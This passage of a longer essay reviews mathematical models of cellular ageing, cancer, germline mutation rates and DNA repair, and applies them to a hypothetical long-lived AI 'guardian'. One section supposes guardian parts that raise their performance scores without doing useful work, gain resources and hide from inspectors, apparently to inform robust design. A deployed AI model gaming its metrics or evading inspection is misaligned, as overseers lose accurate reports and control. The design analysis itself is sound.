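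In practice, they might still repeat some of evolution's mistakes. Engineers find many faults by testing, but tests cover a short time, so a fault that did nothing for 500 years could survive them in the same way that a late-acting mutation survives selection. For example, many older computer systems store the time as a count of seconds that will overflow in January 2038. The flaw did no harm for decades, so programmers kept copying it into new systems. A developer in a hurry might also accept a design that works very well at launch but causes trouble later, which is Williams's trade-off.

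### Two ways for a cell to fail

Nelson and Masel's argument is about evolution inside a single body. When a cell divides, its descendants inherit its damage, including mutations, misfolded proteins and changes in which genes are active. Some lines of cells then grow faster than others and replace them, which Nelson and Masel call intercellular competition.

They describe each cell by two traits. Vigour, v, is how well the cell functions, or the total output it can produce. Cooperation, c, is the share of that output that goes to keeping the whole body running. It includes restraint, such as dying when neighbouring cells signal it to. They call a cell that has lost vigour "senescent" and one that has lost cooperation "cancerous". A "cheating" or "defecting" cell is one that contributes less to the body and leaves more descendants as a result, with no intention implied.

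A body needs cells that are both vigorous and cooperative. Competition between cells helps maintain vigour, because vigorous cells divide faster and replace sluggish ones. But cooperation holds back a cell's own growth, so a cell that stops cooperating can outgrow its neighbours. Competition therefore also helps cancerous cells spread.

For an adult body that has stopped growing, Nelson and Masel's two main equations simplify to:

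Δv̄ = α · cov(v, f) / f̄ + d_v

Δc̄ = α · cov(c, f) / f̄ + d_c

Here Δv̄ and Δc̄ are the changes in average vigour and average cooperation over one time step. The variable f is a cell's ability to compete, f̄ is the average of f, and α is the fraction of cells exposed to competition. The covariance, cov, is positive if cells with more of a trait tend to compete better and negative if they tend to compete worse. The last terms, d_v and d_c, are the average effect of new damage. Both are negative because a random change to a working cell is far more likely to harm it than improve it.

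Without competition, α is zero and only the damage terms remain, so average vigour and average cooperation both fall. With competition, vigorous cells outcompete sluggish ones, so the covariance in the first equation is positive and can cancel out the damage, keeping average vigour steady. But defectors also outcompete cooperative cells, so the covariance in the second equation is negative and adds to the damage. Average cooperation can therefore only fall, which Nelson and Masel compare to a ratchet.

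They illustrated the problem with a simple simulation. Each cell had a 1 in 1,000 chance per step of losing its vigour and a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing its cooperation. The second chance was 100 times lower because only about 1% of human genes affect the risk of cancer. When cells could lose only vigour, a little competition kept a healthy population going indefinitely. When they could lose only cooperation, turning competition off kept the number of cancerous cells small. But each solution made the other problem worse. When both kinds of damage could happen, competition delayed the loss of healthy cells and then let cancer take over. Requiring two mutations to disable a trait, instead of one, delayed the outcome further but didn't prevent it.

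Real animals provide some support for this trade-off. In the adult roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, only germline cells still divide, and only they become cancerous. In adult fruit flies, gut cells also divide, and the flies get gut tumours. Tissues that don't renew themselves escape cancer, but they can't replace damaged cells.

### What the argument assumes

The most important assumption is that few defects harm both a cell's vigor and its cooperation. If cells that stopped cooperating usually became sluggish too, competition would remove them, and a body might stay healthy indefinitely. Nelson and Masel consider this unlikely because the two traits depend largely on different genes. Competition also makes the two defects less likely to occur together, because sluggish cells that still cooperate soon disappear while vigorous defectors multiply. After a while, the defectors tend to be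 the more vigorous cells.

Bodies can get around this for a time. The thymus, an organ that produces immune cells, receives a stream of young cells from stem cells in the bone marrow. Cells that have been in the thymus longer grow poorly and are more prone to cancer, so the new cells can outcompete them. But this works only as long as the new cells are undamaged, and the stem cells that produce them gradually wear out or run out.

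The model also assumes that damage never stops completely, so the argument would not apply to a body with perfect repair. Nelson and Masel reply that damage can also affect the genes responsible for repair, so the rate of damage will probably rise with age.

They acknowledge that their assumptions are enough to make ageing inevitable, but that they haven't shown most of them to be necessary. They also acknowledge that the model gives no timescale, and that good defences against cancer might slow ageing "perhaps even to negligible rates". This concession matters a lot for a guardian, because a system certain to fail after a billion years would be good enough for almost any purpose.

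### How much competition is best?

Michaels and Mahadevan (2022), in *Optimal intercellular competition in senescence and cancer*, built a simpler version of the model that they could solve exactly. In it, cancerous cells multiply at a rate f₀, healthy cells multiply at f₀(1 − k), and senescent cells don't multiply. Here k is the fraction of its growth that a cell gives up to cooperate with the rest of the body. They measure the body's health by multiplying vigour by cooperation, so a cell that has lost either trait adds nothing.

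They found that an intermediate level of competition between cells keeps a body healthy for longest. With too little, senescent cells pile up, and with too much, cancer takes over. The best level depends on how much cooperating slows a cell's growth. If it doesn't slow growth at all, defectors have no advantage and any amount of competition is safe. The more it slows growth, the lower the best level, and above a critical reduction in growth it's best to have no competition at all. When the two kinds of damage are equally common, that critical reduction is half of a cell's growth rate.

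The best level of competition between cells also falls the longer a body has to survive. Competition clears out sluggish cells, which matters more over a short period, but it also favors defectors, and even a slight advantage for them compounds over a long period. If the same holds for a guardian, designers who want it to last for a very long time should keep competition between its parts weak and tolerate some sluggish ones.

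Michaels and Mahadevan also give a formula for the time until half of the cells have stopped cooperating:

t = ln(2 + f/m) / (f + m)

In this formula, f is the defectors' advantage, or how much faster they multiply than healthy cells, and m is the chance per step that a cooperating cell becomes a defector. In the main example, f₀ is 0.004 and k is 0.3, so f is 0.0012. With m at 0.00001, f/m is 120, and t is ln(122)/0.00121, or about 3,970 steps. A step is an arbitrary unit of time, so these numbers are meaningful only when compared with each other.

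Making defects a hundred times rarer less than doubles t. If m falls to 0.0000001, t rises only to about 7,830 steps. Defectors grow exponentially once they exist, so starting with a hundredth as many delays them only for as long as they take to multiply a hundredfold. The table shows how t changes if the defectors' advantage falls as well.

| Defectors' advantage (f) | Half have defected if m = 0.00001 | Half have defected if m = 0.0000001 |
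|---|---|---|
| 0.0012 | 3,970 steps | 7,830 steps |
| 0.00012 | 20,300 steps | 59,000 steps |
| 0 | 69,300 steps | 6.9 million steps |

Cutting defectors' advantage to a tenth helps far more than cutting the defect rate to a hundredth. But if defectors have no advantage, they accumulate only as fast as new defects appear, so cutting the defect rate to a hundredth makes the system last a hundred times as long. Engineers of a guardian should therefore make sure that a faulty part gains no advantage from its fault before they put much effort into making faults rarer.

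The body in the main example would also give little warning, seeming almost unchanged for the first quarter of its life and then failing quickly. Defectors make up about 2% of its cells after 1,000 steps, 8% after 2,000, 23% after 3,000 and over 90% by step 6,000.

The formula assumes a practically infinite number of cells, so that some defectors exist from the beginning. That's reasonable for a human body, where, with tens of trillions of cells and m at 1 in 10 million, millions of cells would defect at every step. But at the same defect rate, a guardian with 1,000 parts would wait about 10,000 steps on average for its first defector, which is longer than the formula gives for half of the population to defect. With m at 1 in a billion, the average wait would be a million steps, while the formula gives 11,700. Making defects rarer therefore helps a small population much more than the formula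 implies.

The researchers also simplify by treating damage as irreversible and ignoring interactions between mutations. Hale, Cánez and Michaels (2025) later described the model as "essentially a toy model" in *Fisher Information and the Dynamics of Multicellular Ageing*. Its numbers shouldn't be taken as estimates for any real body, let alone a guardian, but the logarithm in the formula comes from exponential growth and doesn't depend much on the model's details.

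### Do hydra and flatworms disprove it?

*Forget about major life extension* (Bownds, 2018) quotes the biologist Günter Wagner, who called the argument that ageing is inevitable "as simple as it is powerful". *It's Mathematically Impossible to Beat Aging, Researchers Say* (Neuroscience News) quotes Masel as saying that there was "mathematically no way out". Not everybody accepted this. Masel's wording provoked Josh Mitteldorf, who also builds mathematical models of ageing.

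Mitteldorf (2017), in *In the press this week*, objected that a model can show that something is possible but never that it's impossible, because nature may not fit the model's assumptions. This goes a bit too far, because a valid proof does rule out every case that meets its assumptions. The objection therefore depends on whether living bodies meet them, and Mitteldorf thought that some plainly don't. He pointed to trees and molluscs whose death rates fall for years at a time, and to Pando, a grove of aspens in Utah that is a single organism. He put its age at 80,000 years, though other estimates are much lower.

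Mitteldorf also doubted that the model describes ageing as people experience it. He thought that mutations in the body's cells contribute little to human ageing, which has more to do with inflammation, loss of sensitivity to insulin and shrinkage of the thymus. Nelson and Masel's definition of damage covers more than mutations, so this doesn't refute them. But if Mitteldorf is right, their model describes a limit that people die long before reaching. He and Gregory Fahy later raised his objections in a letter to the journal that had published the paper.

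Nelson and Masel had already discussed falling death rates in their paper. Large animals and plants tend to be safer than small ones, so an organism that keeps growing can become less likely to die for a while, even as its cells deteriorate. They expect this deterioration to eventually outweigh the benefit of growth.

Flatworms are a harder case. *Multicellularity in animals* (Howe, Rink and colleagues, 2022) describes laboratory strains of the flatworm *Schmidtea mediterranea* that reproduce only by splitting in two. No worm in these strains starts life as a single cell, so any defecting cells could pass straight from one worm to the next. Yet the strains have lived in laboratories for decades and seem to function as well as strains that reproduce sexually. Hydra look like another exception, because their death rates stay flat with age and their cells have gone through thousands of divisions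 since the founding polyp.

Nelson and Masel reply that such animals may be ageing too slowly for anyone to notice, as turtles were. They also mention naked mole rats, small African rodents that once seemed ageless, though vets have since found cancers in them. The warning is fair, but it makes the theory very hard to test, because no experiment can rule out very slow ageing.

Hydra and flatworms might also owe some of their success to selection between bodies. A hydra that carries too many defective cells will produce fewer healthy buds, and a flatworm in the same condition may fail to regrow after splitting. The healthier animals then make up more of the next generation. A culture can therefore stay healthy for decades even if every individual in it would eventually decline. This selection is imperfect, since hydra can pass tumours to their buds. Howe and colleagues also report that flatworms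 from asexual populations carry more genetic variety in their mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, than worms from sexual ones. That variety gives selection between cells more differences to act on.

### Does death help life to last?

Nelson and Masel argue that life can go on for so long, even if every body ages, because most organisms pass through a single-celled stage in each generation. At that stage, selection can remove damaged cells without rewarding cheats.

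Cheong, Koh and Jones (2018), in *Multicellular survival as a consequence of Parrondo's paradox*, compared this to a result in game theory, in which a player can sometimes win by alternating between two games that would each lose money if played alone. They argued that life similarly alternates between two losing strategies, single-celled and multicellular, and that it persists because of ageing and death. Nelson and Masel replied in *Unicellular survival precludes Parrondo's paradox* (2018) that single-celled life can survive on its own, so it isn't a losing strategy and there's no paradox to explain. They seem right on this narrow point, since bacteria have never needed a multicellular stage to keep going.

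Selection between bodies also improves the defences against cancer, because animals with poor defences leave fewer offspring. These defences have improved over a very large number of generations, whereas each tumour has to evolve from scratch and its progress is lost when its host dies. Howe and colleagues call cancers "short-sighted" for this reason. The main exceptions are a few cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and clams that can spread from one animal to another. These lines of cells outlive their hosts, and those in dogs have evolved ways to avoid the host's defences.

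A single guardian would lack both of the advantages that bodies have over their tumours. It would have no ancestors whose failures had shaped its defences, although its engineers could run many test versions and learn from how they broke. Any defective parts inside it would also be more like the dog cancer than an ordinary tumour, because they could evolve for as long as the guardian lasted, possibly a million years instead of a few decades.

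### The theory in 2025

Metcalf, Anderson and colleagues (2025) review the current evolutionary theory of aging in *How and why does aging occur?*. They include Nelson and Masel's argument and agree that evolution can slow the decay of cells but that "degradation cannot be completely arrested". Masel is one of the review's eight authors, so their agreement isn't an independent endorsement.

According to the review, the theory predicts that ageing will occur but explains much less about how. In many species, death rates rise exponentially with age, and current theory doesn't explain why that pattern is so widespread. The simplest models instead predict a "wall of death", in which the risk of dying shoots up as soon as an animal stops breeding. With small changes to their assumptions, they predict a plateau. Many of the other proposed models remain "largely data-free". Even genetically identical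 animals in the same surroundings age at quite different rates, which suggests that chance plays a large part.

Natural selection also seems to act later in life than Medawar's argument implies. It acts on many known mutations that cause disease in old age. This may be because grandparents help their grandchildren survive, or because the same mutations also do some harm earlier in life.

Metcalf and colleagues want more models of how bodies correct themselves. In their example, random shocks of size σ keep pushing a quantity such as blood sugar away from its normal level. A fraction β of each deviation carries over to the next step, so a low β means strong correction. The variance is σ²/(1 − β²), which is about 1.3σ² when β is 0.5, 5.3σ² when β is 0.9, and 50σ² when β is 0.99. If the risk of death grows with distance from the normal level, a body can become far more fragile as correction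 weakens, even if the shocks get no worse. A guardian whose error-correcting systems slowly weakened could age in the same way, and its average performance might look normal throughout.

Nobody knows why death rates rise exponentially with age in so many animals, so there's little reason to assume a guardian's hazard would follow the same curve. It could rise more slowly, or stay flat for thousands of years and then jump.

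### A guardian made of many parts

A guardian might consist of thousands of programs, data centres and robots that work semi-independently. In Nelson and Masel's terms, a part has vigour if it works well, and it cooperates if it uses its abilities to protect humanity. A part that took up more and more computing power without helping to protect humanity would be the guardian's version of a cancer.

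This could happen without any part having bad intentions. Suppose the guardian gave more resources to the parts that scored best on some measure of performance. If a fault raised one part's score without improving its work, the guardian would give that part more resources and make more copies of it. Every part might be in perfect working order while the guardian as a whole stopped doing its job. Cancer is therefore a failure of goal fidelity in the parts, and checks for broken parts alone would miss it.

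Unlike a body, a guardian could store an exact copy of each part's original design, compare the working parts with it, and replace any that had gone wrong. The nearest idea in medicine is SENS (Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence), a programme associated with Aubrey de Grey. *SENS vs. the hallmarks of aging* describes it as a proposal to repair the damage that has built up in the body and so reverse its effects. But doctors have no exact copy of a patient's young body to work from.

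A stored original would undermine several of the assumptions behind the claim that ageing is inevitable. Damage could be reversed, and undamaged replacements would never run out, as they eventually do in the bone marrow. The guardian also wouldn't have to rely on competition to remove bad parts. Parts could be inspected for sluggishness and defection separately, so it wouldn't matter that few defects cause both.

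Suppose we add replacement to Michaels and Mahadevan's equation, so that inspectors find and replace each defector with probability r per step. If r is greater than the defectors' advantage, f, defectors never take over and instead settle at a share of roughly m/(r − f). With f and m as in the main example, and r at 0.01, so that a defector lasts about 100 steps on average, about one part in 880 would be defective. That share would stay the same indefinitely, so the guardian would not age. If the inspectors took about 1,700 steps to find each defector, around half of the parts would end up defective.

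This calculation assumes that inspectors can recognise every defect, which is probably its weakest point. Nelson and Masel note that any defence against cancer can become a target. Healthy cells, for example, can divide only a limited number of times, because telomeres, the protective caps on their chromosomes, get shorter with each division. A cell that switches on the enzyme that rebuilds telomeres escapes this limit and gains an advantage.

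If one defect in 1,000 hid a part from inspection, the hidden defectors would multiply unchecked. By the original formula, they would make up half of a large population after about 9,750 steps, so inspection that caught 99.9% of defects would extend the guardian's life by a factor of only about 2.5. A guardian with 1,000 parts would last longer, because its first hidden defector would take about 100,000 steps on average to appear. Its designers could remove the defectors' advantage altogether by not letting parts influence how many copies of themselves the guardian makes.

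The inspectors are also parts of the guardian, so they can go wrong, just as a body's repair genes can. If they all run the same software, a single flaw could stop them all from detecting errors. Inspectors of different designs that check one another would be safer, though they might still all miss a mistake in the original that they compare everything with.

A guardian that learned from experience would be harder to inspect, because its working parts would be meant to differ from the original. Digital error correction can keep the stored copy of the original exact for a very long time, but an inspector would still have to distinguish parts that had learned something useful from parts that had stopped cooperating.

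## How has the germline lasted for about four billion years?

Every living cell comes from an earlier cell, so its line of ancestors is unbroken. In the 1880s the German biologist August Weismann pointed out that when an amoeba splits in two, both halves live on and there is no dead body. A predator can kill an amoeba, but nothing inside it limits how long it can live.

Weismann argued that in animals made of many cells, only the germline, which produces eggs and sperm, keeps this potential. He also proposed that germ cells give rise to body cells, but that changes to body cells during life don't pass to the germline. When he called germ cells immortal, he meant only that they last for a time that seems endless to people.

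The germline, the counterpart of a guardian that builds its own successors, has lasted about a million times longer than the oldest bristlecone pine.

### A chain back to the first common ancestor

All known cellular life descends from a microbe called the last universal common ancestor, or LUCA. Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues (2024), in *The nature of the last universal common ancestor*, estimated that it lived about 4.2 billion years ago (range 4.09 to 4.33 billion). LUCA left no known fossils, so they used a molecular clock, which converts the differences between genes into time. They chose five pairs of genes, each produced by a duplication before LUCA lived. Both copies went through the same later splits between species, so the team could date each split twice. They calibrated the clock with microbial fossils and chemical traces in ancient rocks. Westall (2025), in *What the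 earliest evidence for life tells us*, gives the same range for LUCA but cautions that non-biological processes can affect such traces.

Nobody knows how many cell divisions separate LUCA from a person alive today. If they averaged one a day, the chain would be about 1.5 trillion divisions long. A single line of cells with no side branches would need a failure risk of at most about 1 in 2 trillion per division to have even a 50% chance of surviving that long. No cell is nearly that reliable. The germline could last because dividing cells multiply, so most branches can fail as long as one continues.

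### Many organisms don't set a germline apart

Weismann's division fits people and flies well, because their germ cells separate from the rest of the body early in development, but it doesn't fit all life. According to *Selection for Mitochondrial Quality Drives Evolution of the Germline*, all plants and many animals, including flatworms, hydra and their relatives, make eggs and sperm from stem cells that can also make body tissue.

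Lanfear (2018) argues in *Do plants have a segregated germline?* that there is surprisingly little evidence for the standard view that a plant's germline separates late, shortly before the plant flowers. Cells start to look like germ cells late in a plant's life, but they could have been on a separate line of descent for much longer. In one experiment on thale cress, a small weed, researchers applied a dye that shows up only in cells that have divided. A few cells near the growing tip stayed unstained until the plant began to flower, so they had probably not divided for most of its life. Lanfear calls a slowly dividing line like this a "functional germline", even if some of its cells also go on to make leaves. By an older estimate, such a line might go through as few as 100 divisions per generation, even in a long-lived tree.

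Setting a germline apart keeps mutations in body cells from reaching the offspring and lets the germ cells divide less often. It may also discourage the defecting cells that Nelson and Masel worried about, since a body cell that can never become an egg or sperm can't pass on its advantage. But a strict separation can't be essential to lasting for billions of years, because plants and hydra, which lack one, have unbroken lines of descent too.

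### Copying and repairing the DNA

DNA is a sequence of four kinds of chemical letters, called bases. Each letter on one of its two strands pairs with a particular letter on the other, so a cell can use either strand as a template for a new copy. DNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies DNA, inserts a wrong letter about once in every 100,000. A human cell copies about 12.8 billion letters, counting both strands, each time it divides, so this rate would produce about 128,000 errors per division.

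Two further steps remove nearly all of these errors. In proofreading, the polymerase cuts out a wrong letter it has just added and tries again. Mismatch repair then finds places where the letters on the two strands don't pair properly and replaces the newly added letter. The table uses the approximate improvements given in *Selective Inhibition of DNA Polymerase Proofreading*. *Fidelity of DNA replication* gives a range of 10-fold to 1,000-fold for the gain from proofreading.

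| Stage | Errors per letter copied | Errors per human cell copied |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 1 in 100,000 | 128,000 |
| After proofreading | 1 in 10 million | 1,280 |
| After mismatch repair | 1 in 10 billion | about 1 |

DNA also suffers damage between divisions, from causes such as radiation and the cell's own chemistry. Other repair enzymes cut out the damaged letters and use the opposite strand to fill the gap. The human germline is unusually good at avoiding errors. De Manuel, Przeworski and colleagues report in *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* (2026) that the male germline accumulates single-letter mutations about ten times more slowly than nerve cells do, even though nerve cells don't divide.

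All of this depends on comparing one strand with the other. Once both strands carry the wrong letter, they match, and the cell cannot detect the change. It has no stored original to check against, though a guardian could have one. From then on, the only test of the new letter is whether its carriers live and reproduce.

### Clearing out damaged proteins

Along with DNA, an egg passes on proteins and other cell parts to the embryo, and these can also be damaged. In *A lysosomal switch triggers proteostasis renewal*, Bohnert and Kenyon (2017) studied how the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* avoids passing this damage to its offspring.

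They found clumps of protein in the eggs of young female worms that had no sperm. When the females mated, the clumps began to move and were gone within an hour, before fertilisation took place. Even worms whose sperm couldn't fertilise an egg had clean eggs, so fertilisation itself wasn't the cause. The sperm release a hormone that starts a chain of events in nearby eggs:

1. The egg destroys a protein called GLD-1, which had been blocking the production of a molecular pump.
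2. The egg makes the pump, which fills its lysosomes, small sacs that digest waste, with acid.
3. The lysosomes reach out, surround the clumps and break them down.

Blocking the pump caused clumps to form even in worms with plenty of sperm. In *A genetic screen identifies new steps in oocyte maturation that enhance proteostasis*, Samaddar, Goudeau and colleagues (2021) identified an earlier step, in which a change in another part of the egg allows the egg to assemble the pump.

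Bohnert and Kenyon suggest that delaying the clean-up until fertilisation is close saves energy, because an egg might otherwise have to clean itself continuously for a long time. They also saw lysosomes turn acidic in maturing frog eggs, which hints at a similar clean-up in other animals, though they didn't show frog eggs clearing any clumps.

### Resetting the marks of age

Human germ cells spend two decades or more in an ageing body before they contribute to a child, and they change during that time, although Weismann's followers often described the germline as ageless. Kerepesi, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Epigenetic clocks reveal a rejuvenation event during embryogenesis followed by aging*, tested whether the embryo reverses those changes. An epigenetic clock estimates age from the pattern of methyl groups, small chemical tags on DNA that help control which genes are active. This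 pattern changes fairly predictably with age.

In mice, the estimated age fell during early development, reached its lowest point between days 4.5 and 10.5, and then rose until birth. The lowest point was probably around day 7, roughly when the embryo forms its three basic layers of tissue. On this evidence, the germline ages, and each new embryo resets that age.

Kerepesi and Gladyshev (2023), in *Intersection clock reveals a rejuvenation event during human embryogenesis*, found a similar fall in human data, partly by using stem cells as a stand-in for embryos just after they implant in the womb. They had to train their clock on adult blood, which is very different from embryonic tissue. Chiavellini and Sebastiano (2026), in *From germline immortality to somatic rejuvenation*, think most of the resetting happens earlier, when the future germ cells of a fetus lose nearly all their methyl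 groups, but they acknowledge that nobody has settled how much each stage contributes.

A cell can have a low reading on an epigenetic clock even if its DNA sequence is damaged. Kerepesi and colleagues found almost no rise in the estimated age of stem cells that laboratories had transferred to fresh dishes more than 100 times, although cells grown for that long may pick up harmful mutations. The embryo can rewrite the chemical tags that the clock measures using instructions in its DNA, but it has no comparable instructions for restoring the DNA itself.

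### Losing the failures

Many germ cells never get a chance to produce offspring. A human ovary contains millions of egg cells before birth, but a woman releases only a few hundred in her lifetime. Chiavellini and Sebastiano think some of the others may die because they are defective, but they say that limited resources and normal development could also explain much of the loss.

The case for selection is somewhat stronger for mitochondria, which have their own small genome. As an egg forms, only a subset of the mother's mitochondrial genomes multiplies, so some eggs end up with many faulty copies and others with few. Eggs with the most faulty copies are less likely to produce surviving offspring.

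Further failures come after fertilisation. Zhang and Gladyshev (2023), in *Epigenetic age dynamics and embryonic mortality point to gastrulation*, followed 6,457 frog embryos and found that development went wrong more often at about the time their epigenetic age was lowest. In people, some new mutations cause miscarriages, and others cause disorders that make their carriers less likely to have children. A mutation with a small effect may pass through many generations before its carriers die out.

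### How fast does the text change?

Researchers measure the germline mutation rate by sequencing the DNA of two parents and their offspring and counting the single-letter changes that appear only in the offspring. Bergeron, Besenbacher and colleagues (2023), in *Evolution of the germline mutation rate across vertebrates*, did this for 151 families from 68 species. The last column of the table is calculated from their averages.

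| Group | Species | Mutations per letter per generation | Average wait for the first change in 1,000 letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reptiles | 6 | 1.17 × 10⁻⁸ | 85,000 generations |
| Birds | 18 | 1.01 × 10⁻⁸ | 99,000 generations |
| Mammals | 36 | 0.80 × 10⁻⁸ | 125,000 generations |
| Fishes | 8 | 0.60 × 10⁻⁸ | 168,000 generations |

The differences between the four groups weren't statistically significant. Individual species varied by a factor of 40, but most were represented by only two or three families, so some of that variation is probably noise. De Manuel and colleagues used only estimates based on at least five families or on controlled breeding, and found that rates in animals from worms to whales fall within roughly a factor of ten, between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸.

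Rates per year vary much more, because generations differ in length. Bergeron and colleagues estimated 1.96 × 10⁻⁸ mutations per letter per year for the Texas banded gecko, which breeds at a few months old, and 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the snowy owl. On average, a text of 1,000 letters would get its first change after about 51,000 years in the gecko's germline and about 6 million years in the owl's.

*Human Germline Mutation and the Erratic Evolutionary Clock* reports human mutation rates on the order of 10⁻⁸ per letter of DNA per generation. If changes to a 1,000-letter stretch of DNA make no difference to its carriers, then at a rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ the chance of a change is 1,000 × 1.2 × 10⁻⁸, or about 1 in 83,000, per generation. With generations of 28 years, the first change comes after about 2.3 million years on average.

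That is impressive for a chemical copied through 83,000 successive bodies, but it falls short of the standard set earlier for a guardian, because the text has only a 65% chance of lasting a million years unchanged. The text could be no longer than about 250 letters to have a 90% chance. The full human genome has about 6.4 billion letters, counting the copies from both parents, so a child has about 77 new mutations on average.

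Over 4.2 billion years, even the human mutation rate would destroy almost any unprotected text. Each letter would have changed about 1.8 times on average, and only about 32% would still match the original, compared with 25% for two random texts in a four-letter alphabet. The real figure would probably be even closer to 25%, because most of the germline's history took place in microbes that reproduce far faster than people.

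### How many errors are too many?

The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out in 1971 how accurate copying has to be for selection to preserve a text. Suppose that the best version of a genome has L letters, and that each letter has a chance u of being miscopied. The chance of a perfect copy is (1 − u)ᴸ, or approximately exp(−uL). Suppose also that the best version leaves σ times as many copies as the average faulty version. It can hold its place only if its perfect copies alone outnumber what the faulty versions produce, so that σ · exp(−uL) is greater than 1. Rearranging gives Eigen's error threshold:

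uL < ln(σ)

The left side is the average number of errors per copy. If the best version leaves 2.7 times as many copies as the others, the limit is one error per copy. Above that limit, selection still favours the best version, but errors destroy it faster than it can spread, so the population drifts away from it.

With σ = 2, the first-attempt error rate of 1 in 100,000 would limit a genome to about 69,000 letters. Proofreading raises the limit to 6.9 million, and mismatch repair to 6.9 billion. Moody and colleagues estimate that LUCA's genome had about 2.75 million letters. If LUCA's copying enzymes were no more accurate on the first attempt than modern ones, LUCA must already have had some kind of error correction.

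Most microbes stay far below the predicted limit of one mutation per genome copied. *Fidelity in Archaeal Information Processing* reports a rate of 0.003 to 0.004 across bacteria, fungi and the viruses that infect bacteria, about 300 times below that limit. Yeast strains that lose both proofreading and mismatch repair can mutate so quickly that they die out, though some escape through further mutations that make copying more accurate. *Mutator Suppression and Escape from Replication Error–Induced Extinction in Yeast* reports that removing a mismatch repair gene from escaped strains that lacked proofreading raised the mutation rate 157-fold.

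People would be well over the limit if all 77 mutations per child counted, but L in Eigen's formula should include only the letters where a change affects survival or reproduction, and most new human mutations affect neither. The formula also leaves out sex, which makes harmful mutations easier to remove.

### Muller's ratchet and the value of sex

Eigen's threshold applies even to an infinitely large population. In a small one, a lineage can decay through bad luck even when its mutation rate is well below the threshold. The geneticist Hermann Muller described this process, now called Muller's ratchet, in 1964. In a population that reproduces without sex, offspring inherit all of their parent's harmful mutations and sometimes acquire another. If the few individuals with the fewest harmful mutations all die without offspring, the population loses its best genome and can recover it only if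 a mutation reverses, which is rare. The next-best genome then becomes the best, until it is lost in the same way.

Its speed depends mainly on how many individuals are in the best group. In a simple model, that number is

n₀ = N · exp(−U/s)

where N is the size of the population, U is the average number of new harmful mutations per individual, and s is the fraction by which each one reduces the number of offspring. With a million individuals, U = 0.1 and s = 0.01, the best group has only about 45 members, so it could easily disappear. With 10,000 individuals, the formula gives less than one, and the ratchet turns quickly. But if U is 0.003, as in a typical microbe, about 74% of the population is in the best group. Bacteria can therefore go without sex for a very long time, as long as their populations stay large and their copying stays accurate.

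Sex can undo the ratchet through recombination, the mixing of DNA from two parents. If each parent has one harmful mutation, on different chromosomes, a quarter of their children on average will inherit neither and so have a better genome than either parent. Another quarter will inherit both, and if one of those children dies young, its death removes two mutations from the population at once. Bacteria don't have sex in this sense, but they sometimes take up genes from one another, which can replace a broken gene with a working one.

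### Why isn't the copying perfect?

Harmful mutations greatly outnumber helpful ones, so evolution should keep reducing the mutation rate. According to the drift barrier hypothesis, associated with the biologist Michael Lynch, the rate stops falling when a further reduction would help its carriers too little for selection to favor it. Chance also affects how many offspring an individual has, and in a small population it can easily outweigh a small advantage.

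As a rough rule, selection can't reliably favour an advantage smaller than 1/(2Nₑ), where Nₑ is the effective population size, the size of an idealised population in which chance would have the same influence. A repair enzyme that gave its carriers one extra offspring per 100,000 would be almost as likely to disappear as a useless one if Nₑ were 10,000, but much more likely to spread than a useless one if Nₑ were 100 million.

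The broad pattern fits the hypothesis. Single-celled organisms with huge populations have mutation rates per generation 100 to 1,000 times lower than those of vertebrates, and Bergeron and colleagues found that vertebrates with larger long-term populations tend to have lower rates. De Manuel and colleagues are less sure that the hypothesis explains the differences among mammals. Long-lived animals tend to have small populations, so chance should leave them with less accurate DNA copying. But a faulty repair gene that adds mutations every year would do more damage in a species with long generations, so selection would remove it more effectively. The two effects may roughly cancel out, which could explain why animals have such similar mutation rates per generation.

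Another possible explanation is that more accurate copying takes too much time or energy. Two heat-loving microbes have error rates about five times lower than those of other microbes, so greater accuracy is possible, at least for them. Either way, the germline's mutation rate reflects how much accuracy benefited past populations. It doesn't limit how accurately a guardian could copy itself, because engineers can add error correction whether or not it improves reproduction.

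The drift barrier also applies to the rest of the genome. In a small population, a very slightly harmful mutation can spread by chance to every member. The germline therefore decays somewhat, and only occasional helpful mutations offset this decay.

### Can animals last without sex?

If Muller's ratchet is a serious problem, animals that give up sex should die out fairly soon, and most of them seem to. All-female species are found in many animal groups, including lizards, fish and insects, but nearly all have close relatives that reproduce sexually. This suggests that they gave up sex recently, and that few earlier all-female species have survived.

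Bdelloid rotifers, microscopic animals that live in ponds and damp moss, are the most famous apparent exception. Biologists have described several hundred species but have never confirmed a male, and the group is probably tens of millions of years old. Bdelloids can survive drying out completely, which breaks their DNA into pieces that they rejoin when water returns. When they use one copy of a chromosome as a template for repairing another, a good version of a gene can overwrite a bad one. They have also acquired an unusually large number of genes from bacteria, fungi and plants.

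Bdelloids may not be entirely asexual, however. Recent genetic studies have found combinations of shared variants that are hard to explain unless individuals sometimes exchange DNA. Even rare exchange could greatly slow the ratchet, and it would be easy to miss in an animal this small. Darwinulids, a family of tiny crustaceans, also seemed to be asexual, since their fossils suggested they had lived without males for about 200 million years. In 2006, zoologists reported a few living males in one species, but nobody knows whether they still play any part in reproduction.

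The ancient asexual groups are therefore weak evidence that a complex lineage can last for tens of millions of years without genetic exchange between its members, but better evidence that repair between duplicate copies helps.

### What has stayed the same since LUCA?

The genetic code, the set of rules by which cells translate three-letter words in DNA into amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, has lasted especially well. *Looking for the Last Universal Common Ancestor (LUCA)* describes it as "next to identical for all life forms". One of the few exceptions is in the mitochondria of human cells, where a word that normally means "stop" codes for an amino acid.

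Parts of ribosomal RNA have also barely changed. This molecule forms the core of the ribosome, which assembles proteins. A few short stretches are so similar in all known organisms that microbiologists use them to find the ribosomal genes of unknown microbes in soil and seawater. At the rate of change calculated above, an unprotected sequence would have become almost unrecognisable long ago.

Mutations still happen in these stretches. About 130 million babies are born each year, each with about 77 new mutations, for a total of about 10 billion. The human genome has about 3.2 billion positions, so on average each position changes about three times a year somewhere in the human population. The letters in these stretches have stayed the same in nearly every species for billions of years because organisms in which they change tend to die early or leave fewer descendants.

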